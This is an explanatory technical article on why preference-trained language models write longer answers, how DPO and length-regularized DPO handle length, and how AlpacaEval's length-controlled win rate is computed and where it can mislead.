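# Judging length-debiased preference optimization with length-controlled win rates

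## Why preference-trained models write longer answers, and how judges score them

Preference optimization trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred, to make it more likely to produce the preferred kind. In chatbot training, it usually follows pre-training on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. It tends to make models more helpful and their answers longer. Researchers have proposed many length fixes, which are changes to preference training meant to stop it from rewarding length itself. To show that a fix works, they mostly report how often another language model prefers the new answers to those of a fixed competitor, after a statistical adjustment for length. Whether a higher adjusted score reflects better answers or only shorter ones depends partly on how the extra length arises.

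### Preference pairs and the DPO objective

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Human raters chose the preferred answers in two widely used collections, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and the Reddit TL;DR summaries. In other collections, the preferences come from upvotes on a question-and-answer site or are generated automatically.

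To turn such choices into something a model can learn from, most methods use the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%.

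The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a separate reward model that estimates these scores and then trains the language model to earn a high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate model is unnecessary. They began with the usual aim of RLHF, a high reward without straying far from a reference model, and worked out what the best possible policy for that aim looks like. Solving for the reward gives

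$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the optimal model gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before preference training. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference. The term $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the score of one answer from that of another. What remains, written for the model in training, is the answer's implicit reward:

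$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Putting the implicit rewards of both answers into the Bradley–Terry formula yields the objective of direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of weights that training adjusts, $\pi_\theta$ is the model with those weights, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those pairs. An answer's implicit reward is positive when the model is more likely than the reference model to give that answer. Training lowers the loss by raising the preferred answer's implicit reward relative to the rejected one's, and it gives the most weight to pairs where the rejected answer currently has the higher implicit reward.

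### How length enters the training

The objective has no term for length, but length can still enter through the data. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that the longer answer in a pair was the preferred one 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the time in three datasets. A model can therefore satisfy part of the preference signal by writing more. They also trained models by reinforcement learning with length as the only reward. On two of the datasets, these models beat their starting point in 56% and 64% of judged comparisons, compared with 58% and 63% for models trained with a learned reward model. On the first of these two datasets, only 2% of the rise in reward from ordinary training remained when the researchers compared answers of similar length.

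A slight length imbalance in the preference data is enough to make models write longer answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the two human-labelled collections. Preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for rejected ones in the dialogues, and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. Yet models trained on these pairs with DPO wrote answers about twice as long on average. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's answers, but length accounted for 30–46% of its variance on answers the trained models wrote. So someone who inspects only the training pairs, or the reward on those pairs, can miss the problem.

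There is also a route through the arithmetic. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and so is its implicit reward:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^t \mid x, y^{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^t \mid x, y^{<t})}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, $y^t$ the token at position $t$, and $y^{<t}$ the tokens before it. Suppose that every token in both answers has a log-ratio of 0.02. A preferred answer of 300 tokens then sums to 6 and a rejected one of 100 tokens to 2, a lead of 4 (before multiplication by $\beta$) that comes from length alone. With the lengths reversed, the preferred answer trails by 4. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, call these overestimated and underestimated rewards, and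 argue that they make DPO favour long, plausible answers over short, sound ones.

A larger lead for the preferred answer reduces the pair's weight in the training step, because the model already seems to rank the pair correctly. But each token of the preferred answer adds its own term to the update, so a longer answer adds more terms. At the very start of training, the model equals its reference, so all log-ratios are zero and all pairs carry the same weight. Length can then affect the update only through the number of terms.

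The standard way to fix the arithmetic is to average over tokens instead of summing. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) does this because the reward gap between two answers of unequal length otherwise partly reflects length. In the example above, averaging makes the rewards equal, as they should be. But averaging doesn't change the labels, so if raters chose the longer answer more often, longer answers still win more often in the data.

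### How wordy chatbots are in 2026

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, tested 76 chatbots, the newest from late 2025, on 304 prompts for which a short answer is enough. For each prompt they wrote a minimal sufficient answer ("George Orwell" for the question of who wrote *1984*) and counted how many more characters each chatbot used. Their index is the average of the median excesses for three kinds of prompt: empty or ambiguous messages, simple factual questions and one-line coding tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest index, at 22.7 characters. The index was 86.8 for GPT-5.2, 97 for Claude Opus 4.5, about 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1,427 for GLM-4.5.

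Newer models were only slightly wordier. Across 57 models, the correlation between release date and wordiness was 0.21, so release date explains about 4% of the variation. GLM-4.7, a later model in the same family as GLM-4.5, scored 66.3, so developers can evidently reduce the excess. The benchmark does not compare models before and after preference training, so it cannot show how much of the excess that training causes.

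Output length grows faster on harder tasks. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites 2025 estimates by the research group Epoch AI that mean output length on benchmark questions grows about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and about fivefold for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

Some long answers come from good models, which complicates any correction for length. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), expert reference answers average 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320. Longer answers went with higher accuracy across the tested models (a rank correlation of about 0.7). Yet GPT-5.5 reached the second-highest accuracy with about 990 words, and a reading of the answers found that the extra length was largely headings, recited background and undisputed legal elements. *Legal Research Bench* interprets the correlation as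 the more capable models in its test writing longer answers, with length itself adding little to accuracy. A correction that treated the whole correlation as bias would penalize models for being more capable.

### Judges, baselines and raw win rates

Open-ended prompts have no answer key, and human raters are slow and expensive. Researchers therefore use a judge, a language model that compares two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. One answer comes from the tested model and the other from the baseline, a fixed model with which every tested model is compared. The raw win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. If that probability is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 on three prompts, the raw win rate is 50%, the same as a model would get against itself.

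AlpacaEval, the benchmark behind many of the published claims about length fixes, works this way with 805 prompts. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline, then tested the same model with an added instruction about length. Its raw win rate was 50.0% without one, 22.9% when they asked it to be as concise as possible while giving all the necessary information, and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. Some of that 41-point spread may not be bias, since a terse answer can leave out something useful. But the spread comes from a single model, and it is larger than most differences that papers on new training methods report.

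A raw win-rate gain from preference training therefore reflects both better answers and longer ones. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports gains with and without length matching for Tülu 2, a family of open models. DPO raised the smallest model's win rate by 4.73 points on ordinary AlpacaEval and by 3.20 points on a version whose reference answers match the tested model's in length. For the largest model, the gains were 8.33 and 6.96 points. About two-thirds of the gain remained after matching for the smallest model and five-sixths for the largest, but these shares are only rough because the two versions use different reference answers.

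### What a higher adjusted score can mean

Judges that favor longer answers make it hard to evaluate methods for reducing length. When Singhal and colleagues added a length penalty to reinforcement learning on one dataset, answers shrank from 94 to 72 tokens, and the judges preferred them to the unpenalized model's answers only 44% of the time. On another dataset, keeping the model closer to its starting point cut answers from 230 to 120 tokens, and the judges preferred the shorter answers 45% of the time. Either result could mean that the shorter answers were worse, or that they were just as good and the judges favored length. The raw win rate cannot distinguish these explanations, so researchers turn to an adjusted score, usually AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate. It uses a regression to predict what the win rate would be if the tested model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

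If this score goes up after a length fix, the answers may be better, they may be shorter but no better, or the adjustment may be wrong.

Researchers who propose a fix for length bias usually claim that it improves answers, and it can. A model that can no longer lower its loss by writing more may have to learn something else from the same pairs. Singhal and colleagues balanced the training pairs in their technical question-and-answer data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. The model's answers shortened from 257 tokens to 148, and judges preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time, without any adjustment for length. This is stronger evidence than a rise in an adjusted score, because any preference for length among the judges counted against the shorter answers. With the same balancing on a dialogue dataset, judges preferred the new answers only 44% of the time.

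A model's length-controlled win rate can also rise when its answers get shorter but no better. Suppose a fix only removes padding, and the judge rates the trimmed answers the same as the padded ones. The raw win rate does not change. But if the regression estimates that this judge generally favours length, it deducts less from the trimmed answers than it did from the padded ones, so the adjusted score rises. Shorter answers save readers time and operators money, so the gain may be well worth having, but it does not reflect better knowledge or reasoning. Shortening answers does not always raise the score, either. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its length-controlled win rate was 41.9%, compared with 50.0% for its ordinary answers.

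The adjustment can also be wrong. Dubois and colleagues constructed a case by taking answers from GPT-4 and cutting nearly all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate of the truncated set was 3.7%. Because the short answers lost and the full-length ones won, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. The published score constrains the length term, which reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. A length fix that was not designed to game the score would not truncate answers like this. But any fix that shortens answers a great deal leaves the regression with few near the baseline's length, so the prediction depends more on the assumed shape of the length effect than on comparisons the judge has made.

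## AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate and how it is computed

The length-controlled win rate comes from a logistic regression that Dubois and colleagues fit to judgments AlpacaEval has already collected, so it needs no new answers from the tested model or new calls to the judge. Papers on preference training still rely on it. For example, *SP^2DPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO, reports both raw and length-controlled win rates and follows the official procedure for the length-controlled rate.

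### The judgments behind the score

AlpacaEval's 805 instructions come from five public collections of prompts. Its developers meant them to resemble the prompts people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early open chatbot from Stanford University. The project's documentation, *alpaca eval*, reports that win rates on these instructions and on the demo prompts agree closely (R² = 0.97).

GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. As the judge, it receives the instruction and the two answers in random order and outputs a single token that names the better one. AlpacaEval records the probability the judge gave each of the two possible tokens, not just its choice, so a near-tie counts as roughly half a win.

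The developers knew early on that length mattered. In the first version of the benchmark, their GPT-4 judge favoured the longer answer about 68% of the time, and human crowd workers did so about 64% of the time. Since people seemed to share the preference, the developers did not correct for it. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, anyone who wanted a higher rank could train or prompt a model to write more. Dubois and colleagues argue that this exploited the judge in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

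The length-controlled win rate is meant to keep the properties of an ordinary win rate. It should lie between 0% and 100%, a model should get 50% against itself, and if one model gets 70% against another, the other should get 30%. A regression of the right form preserves these properties, but dividing the win rate by answer length would not.

### The three terms of the regression

A logistic regression adds up several terms and passes the sum through the logistic function $\sigma$, the same function that turns score differences into probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model. Let $\Delta_x$ be the length of the tested model's answer to instruction $x$ minus the length of the baseline's answer. The predicted probability that the judge prefers the tested model $m$ to the baseline $b$ is

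$$q_x = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} \;+\; \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta_x}{\text{sd}(\Delta)}\Big)}_{\text{length}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The model term is one number for the whole benchmark. It measures the part of the judge's preference that stays the same across instructions and lengths. Here $\theta$ no longer stands for a network's weights.

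The length term divides the difference in length between the model's answer and the baseline's by the standard deviation of these differences over all instructions. The tanh function then maps the result to a value between −1 and 1. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets 0.76, two standard deviations give 0.96, and three give 0.995. Once an answer is much longer than the baseline's, further length hardly changes the prediction. Dubois and colleagues chose this shape because they expected the effect of length to level off.

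The length coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ sets the weight of this scaled difference. With a coefficient of 0.8, being two standard deviations longer adds 0.77 to the sum, which raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 68%. The scaled difference depends on how much the model's length differences vary. For an answer that is 400 characters longer, it is 0.76 if their standard deviation is 400 characters, but only 0.46 if it is 800.

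In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$ for the baseline, and $\psi_m$ is how strongly the tested model's chance of winning depends on that difficulty. For instance, if GPT-4 Turbo is unusually good at coding, most models will lose more often on coding prompts, regardless of answer length. The term accounts for some of this variation, which makes the estimates of the other two terms more precise.

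Swapping the two models flips the sign of every term, because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$. The two win rates therefore still add up to 100%, as the developers wanted.

### Fitting one model at a time

Each model has three parameters and each instruction has one. With 128 models, there are 1,189 parameters and 103,040 judgments, which is ample data to estimate them. But if all the parameters were fitted jointly, adding a model to the leaderboard would change the scores of all the others.

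Dubois and colleagues avoid this by fitting in two steps. They first estimate how difficult each instruction is with a joint regression over all models, fixing $\psi_m - \psi_b$ at 1. They keep only these 805 difficulties from that regression, then estimate $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ separately for each model from that model's 805 judgments. To avoid overfitting, they use five-fold cross-validation and a penalty on large coefficients.

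AlpacaEval gives each model its own length coefficient. The coefficient describes how the judge's preference varied with length among that model's answers, so two versions of the same model can get different coefficients from the same judge. LMSYS (2024) estimates one length effect for all models together. LMSYS is the group behind Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models.

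The last step is to set the length term to zero and average the predictions over the instructions:

$$\text{LC}(m,b) = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\Big]$$

The resulting length-controlled win rate is a prediction about answers the model never wrote, because nobody shortens or lengthens any text to compute it.

### A worked example

If there is no instruction term and the scaled length difference (the output of tanh) is the same for all of a model's answers, a single calculation gives the win rate for the whole benchmark.

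A model has a model term of −0.4 and a length coefficient of 0.8. Its answers are long, with a scaled difference of +0.5. Its raw win rate is

$$\sigma(-0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.5) = \sigma(0) = 50.0\%$$

A length fix then shortens the answers, so that the scaled difference becomes −0.2, and changes nothing else:

$$\sigma(-0.4 + 0.8 \times (-0.2)) = \sigma(-0.56) = 36.4\%$$

The raw win rate falls by 13.6 points, although the model term is the same. With the length term set to zero, both versions get $\sigma(-0.4) = 40.1\%$. As intended, the adjusted score does not change when only length changes.

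The example assumes that the coefficient is known, but AlpacaEval has to estimate it. AlpacaEval could not do so if all answers really had the same scaled difference, because a weak model helped by its length and a better model unaffected by length would produce identical data. The estimate requires answers both longer and shorter than the baseline's, a condition called positivity. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check this condition.

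An error in the coefficient directly changes the score. If the shortened model's raw win rate is still 36.4% but the regression estimates the coefficient as 0.3, the model term must be −0.5 to fit the data, and the length-controlled rate is 37.8%. With an estimate of 1.6, the model term is −0.24 and the rate is 44.0%. The long version's rate is still 40.1%, so the same fix would appear to lower the rate by about two points with the first estimate and raise it by about four with the second.

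Suppose that the shortened model still wins 50.0% of the time. With a coefficient of 0.8, its model term must be +0.16, so its length-controlled win rate is 54.0%, 13.9 points above the long version's. If the judge does reward length this strongly in these answers, the shorter answers must have made up for the lost length with better content, and the rise is deserved. If the text that the fix removed made no difference to the judge's choices, the content is no better than before and the rise comes from a wrong coefficient, but the score is the same as in the first case.

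### Length as a mediator

Dubois and colleagues describe the adjustment in terms of causal inference. The choice of model affects the judge's preference directly, through what the answer says, and indirectly, through the answer's length. Length is therefore a mediator, a variable through which a cause has part of its effect. The raw win rate combines both effects. The length-controlled win rate estimates the controlled direct effect, which is the effect of changing the model while holding the mediator fixed, here at a length difference of zero.

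The length-controlled win rate treats everything that works through length as unwanted, but an answer is often longer because it contains more. If someone asks which medicines to avoid with a certain drug, an answer that covers five interactions is more useful than one that covers two, and usually longer. The regression receives only the two lengths and the judge's preference, so if a model's more complete answers are also longer and win more often, much of the benefit of completeness ends up in the length term, which the final step removes. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge this in part, listing as a limitation that the score assumes one wants to compare the models as if their answers were equally long.

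The same assumption can give too much credit to short answers. When GPT-4 wrote concise answers, human raters in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* preferred them to AlpacaEval's reference answers 10.8% of the time. The judge's raw win rate for them was 16.0%, and the length-controlled rate was 35.2%. The raters may also have favored longer answers, since the answers they compared differed in length. Still, the adjustment raised the score by 19 points, further from the human rate, so at least some of the increase probably rewarded answers that people found worse than the reference.

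Estimating a controlled direct effect also requires including anything that influences both the mediator, here length, and the outcome. The instruction term accounts for how difficult a prompt is for the baseline, but not for the tested model's knowledge of the subject. A model might write longer answers on subjects where its knowledge is stronger, and win on those subjects because of that knowledge. The regression would then overestimate the length coefficient, making the adjusted score too low for a model with mostly long answers and too high for one with mostly short answers.

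### Prompting for longer and shorter answers

Dubois and colleagues gave the concise and detailed prompts to five models besides GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows each model's raw and adjusted win rates, in percent, for each prompt.

| Model | Concise, raw | Concise, adjusted | Standard, raw | Standard, adjusted | Detailed, raw | Detailed, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
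| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the range across the three prompts shrinks from 41.4 points in raw win rate to 9.7 in adjusted win rate. Asking for detail raises its raw rate by 14.3 points but its adjusted rate by only 1.6. Mixtral's adjusted rate barely changes. Dubois and colleagues measure overall sensitivity as the standard deviation across the three prompts relative to the average score, which falls from about 25% to 10% with the adjustment.

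The improvement is uneven. Claude 2.1's range narrows from 15.2 points to 12.1, and asking it for detail still raises its adjusted win rate by 5 points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca 7B, the adjustment widens the range in points but also raises their scores, so the relative spread falls for GPT-3.5 Turbo and stays about the same for Alpaca. The ranking can also change. Mixtral ranks below GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 with the standard prompt but above both when all three are concise. In a similar test, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one trained model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by changing the requested length.

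It isn't clear how much of this movement is a failure of the length correction, because a good score should fall when a terse answer is worse. The test didn't measure answer quality separately, so it can't distinguish a drop caused by worse answers from an uncorrected preference for length. But adding one sentence to the prompt can evidently move the adjusted score by five points or more, which matters when someone credits a gain of that size to a new training method.

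### Agreement with human votes

Dubois and colleagues tested whether the adjusted score is also closer to what people prefer by comparing it with Chatbot Arena. They used the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. Across 38 models on both leaderboards, the correlation rose from 0.94 for the raw win rate to 0.98 for the adjusted one. In a ranking of 38 models, these values correspond to typical disagreements of about 3.8 and 2.2 places.

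The improvement has a bootstrap p-value of 0.07. A bootstrap repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data to measure how much the result depends on which items were sampled. The p-value is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the gain is likely but not firmly established.

The changes in individual ranks are plausible. The adjustment lowered the score of a Mistral model that the company Snorkel had trained with DPO from 34.9% to 30.0%, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 29.0% to 40.4%. The Snorkel model's answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, and each was the best of 16 attempts. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were 44% shorter than the baseline's, rose 20 places. Dubois and colleagues found that open models trained on human preferences tended to lose the most places, which fits the suspicion that some developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward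 longer answers.

Arena voters may like long answers too, and the Arena ranking in this comparison had no correction for length. This makes the result more convincing, because if the judge and the voters rewarded length equally, removing its effect from only the judge's ranking should have made the two rankings agree less. They agreed more, which suggests that the judge rewarded length more than the voters did, at least across these 38 models.

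It is less certain how far the result extends to other settings, because Dubois and colleagues tested the method only on AlpacaEval, whose instructions are fairly simple and in English, and with one judge prompt. They do not try to solve other problems with judges. AlpacaEval's documentation warns that automatic judges give more weight to style than to content such as factual accuracy, so a confident but wrong answer can still score well after the correction for length. The documentation also advises against using the benchmark in place of human evaluation for important decisions, such as whether to deploy a model.

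### Alternative corrections and the truncation test

Dubois and colleagues compared their correction with two simpler ones that others had proposed. The length-normalized win rate divides the raw rate by a logistic function of the average difference in length. The length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one for the model's answers that are longer than the baseline's and one for those that are shorter.

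| Measure | Raw | Length-controlled | Length-normalized | Length-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with Chatbot Arena | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Relative spread across verbosity prompts | 26% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Points gained by truncated answers | 0.0 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 40.8 |

The last row uses GPT-4 answers that were all truncated except for a few good ones. Balancing raises their win rate from 3.7% to about 44.5%, because the few intact answers that are longer than the baseline's form a separate group, which gets the same weight as the hundreds of truncated answers. Normalization performs best in this test, but it does worse on the other two measures.

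The regression goes wrong on this set because either a low model term or a high length coefficient could explain the losses. Without a restriction, the regression uses the length coefficient to explain some of them, so setting the length term to zero raises the score to 25.9%.

To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on the length coefficient. The regression then attributes poor results to the model term first and uses length only for what remains, which lowers the score to 12.2%. They report that the penalty hardly affects ordinary models. It has to be weak, because a penalty strong enough to force the coefficient to zero would return the score to roughly the raw win rate and leave padding uncorrected.

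Truncation would be a poor way to cheat. The leaderboard lists ordinary GPT-4 at 38.1% adjusted, so cutting its answers lowered its score even without the penalty. The test matters because the adjustment added points that reflect no gain in quality, and a real length-debiasing method could benefit in the same way to a lesser degree. If the method mostly damages the answers it shortens most, the regression will attribute part of the damage to length and add it back. The adjusted score may then stay level, or even rise, while the answers get worse.

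### From ranking many models to comparing two variants

Most papers about length fixes compare a model trained with ordinary DPO to the same model trained with the fix. The correlation of 0.98 is little evidence that the win rate orders such a pair correctly, because it covers models of very different ability, and most pairs among them are easy to order. Swapping every neighbouring pair in the Arena's ranking of 38 models (first with second, third with fourth, and so on) would give a ranking that still correlates at 0.996 with the original, even though all 19 of these close comparisons would be wrong.

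Models of different origin can also differ by tens of points in answer quality, so an error of a few points in the length adjustment rarely changes their order. Two training variants of one model usually contain much the same knowledge, and a length fix deliberately changes the length of their answers, so an error in the adjustment can be as large as the whole difference between them.

Agreement with the Arena weakens as models get closer in quality. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) examined 20 top models and found a Spearman correlation of 0.919 between the length-controlled rate and the Arena. The length-controlled rate clearly separated 83.2% of the model pairs, meaning that the confidence intervals of the two scores did not overlap, which leaves about 32 of the 190 pairs undecided. Li and colleagues were presenting a competing benchmark,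 Arena-Hard, but they are right that a benchmark can have a high rank correlation and still be unable to distinguish two checkpoints from the same training run.

The length-controlled rate's advantage over the raw win rate is also smaller among top-ranking models. *WildBench*, a benchmark of difficult prompts from real users, reports that the length-controlled rate has a Pearson correlation of 0.89 with Arena ratings for these models, compared with 0.87 for the raw rate. These figures are not directly comparable with the rank correlations of 0.98 and 0.94, because Pearson correlation compares values instead of ranks. But a difference of 0.02 among strong models is weak evidence for trusting the adjustment in a close comparison. *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, an analysis of more than 40 benchmarks, finds that often overlooked choices of method can considerably change the results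 of such agreement tests.

Changing the judge gives a similar result. When Dubois and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large as the judge, the order of five models stayed the same, but the size of the differences between them changed. Claude 3 Opus led Mistral Large by 7.7 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, by 15.1 with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, and by 2.0 with Mistral Large as the judge. A paper that reports a 5-point gain relies on the size of a difference, which is much less stable than the order of the models.

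Some evidence suggests that AlpacaEval can rank training methods. For the first version, its developers collected about 18,000 human judgments on 22 models, 13 of which came from different methods of learning from human feedback. The win rates according to people and according to the judge had a Pearson correlation of 0.94. This test is closer to the comparisons in papers on preference training, but it used an earlier judge and baseline, and it supports only the raw win rate, since the length adjustment did not exist yet. The other nine models, six of them from OpenAI, also widen the range of quality, which probably raises the correlation.

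Chance adds to the difficulty, since the standard error of a raw win rate on 805 instructions can be as high as about 1.8 points. Comparing two variants on the same instructions can reduce the error in the difference between their win rates, but uncertainty in two separately estimated length coefficients also affects the length-controlled rate.

A more direct test would have people vote on versions of a single model trained in different ways, then check whether the length-controlled rate ranks them in the same order. Collecting such votes is feasible. For LMArena's *preference proxy evaluations*, researchers used DPO to train a version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for each of several reward models. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons of these versions. Each pair received about 190 votes, which gives a margin of error of about ±7 points. Pooling each version's roughly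 2,000 comparisons narrows the margin to about ±2 points, which is precise enough to check the larger gains that papers report for length fixes but not the smallest ones.

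## Length-regularized DPO, tested at equal average length

Park and colleagues, who found that DPO roughly doubled the length of answers, also proposed one of the first fixes. They subtract a small penalty for each token from the reward, and later papers call the method R-DPO, for regularized DPO. To test it, they plotted each model's win rate against the average length of its answers and compared models with the same average length, rather than using a regression like AlpacaEval's.

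### From a length penalty to a new loss

The derivation follows that of DPO, except that R-DPO first takes $\alpha$ times the number of tokens off the reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The last term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The best possible policy for this aim is

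$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - \alpha|y|}{\beta}\Big)$$

Each additional token multiplies an answer's weight by $e^{-\alpha/\beta}$. If two answers have the same reward and the same probability under the reference model, but one is 10 tokens longer, then with $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy gives the longer one 37% of the shorter one's probability.

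Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \alpha|y| + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

The term with $Z(x)$ cancels as it does in DPO. Written with the implicit reward $s_\theta$, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

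The length penalty has a plus sign because the sum inside $\sigma$ models why raters preferred one answer, and the length term accounts for part of that preference before the model has learned anything. At the start of training, both implicit rewards are zero. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a preferred answer that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a lead of 1, so the pair's weight in the training step is 0.27 instead of 0.50. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. The model therefore learns most from pairs in which raters chose the shorter answer, since a liking for length cannot explain those choices.

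The derivation does not determine the value of $\alpha$. Raters like some longer answers because they contain more information, but the penalty per token is the same for that information as for padding.

### Why DPO overshoots the lengths in its data

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model keeps scoring new answers during training. The language model can drift towards long answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, which the reward model then scores too highly. DPO never scores new answers during training, so Park and colleagues were surprised to find what looked like the same failure.

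Their explanation relies on a DPO model being, by construction, the optimal policy for its own implicit reward. If the model writes long answers, that reward must favour length somewhere. On the dataset's answers, the reward barely favours length, and with a strong penalty the correlation turns negative. On the models' own answers, however, the reward rises with length in every case, including for models trained with the penalty. Park and colleagues conclude that training fits the reward to a narrow range of answers and that the bias appears when the model produces answers outside it.

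Part of that correlation, though, arises because the implicit reward is a sum of per-token log-ratios. On text sampled from the model itself, each token's expected log-ratio is zero or positive, whatever the training data rewarded, so longer samples tend to have higher sums even if training gave the model no tendency towards length. The sample lengths are better evidence of drift. They grow as $\beta$ gets smaller, as expected if a weaker constraint to stay near the reference model allows more drift.

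The timing of the drift also fits this account. In one run on the dialogue data, answers from ordinary DPO grew to almost twice their starting length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept growing. With the penalty, length barely rose during that first tenth, and the win rate climbed steadily over two passes. The penalized model finished with a higher win rate, answers almost half as long, and less than 40% of the divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO learns length first, because it is easy, and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers.

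### Two comparisons with ordinary DPO

The main experiments use Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues and the Reddit TL;DR summaries. Park and colleagues trained models with $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. At each value, they trained without a length penalty and with two different strengths of it. They then sampled 256 answers to held-out prompts from each model. GPT-4 compared each answer with the one human raters had preferred in the dataset, seeing the two in random order.

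The plots show 90% confidence intervals. With 256 judgments, the interval for a win rate near 50% is about ±5 points. For the difference between two models, it is about ±7 points if their errors are independent, so the experiment can detect large gains but not the gains of a few points that papers on length fixes often report.

Adding the penalty while keeping $\beta$ fixed made answers considerably shorter and left win rates almost unchanged. Win rates rose slightly on the dialogues and fell slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. Since GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, similar win rates with shorter answers may mean that the content improved a little. They may also mean that the extra text had little effect on GPT-4's judgments.

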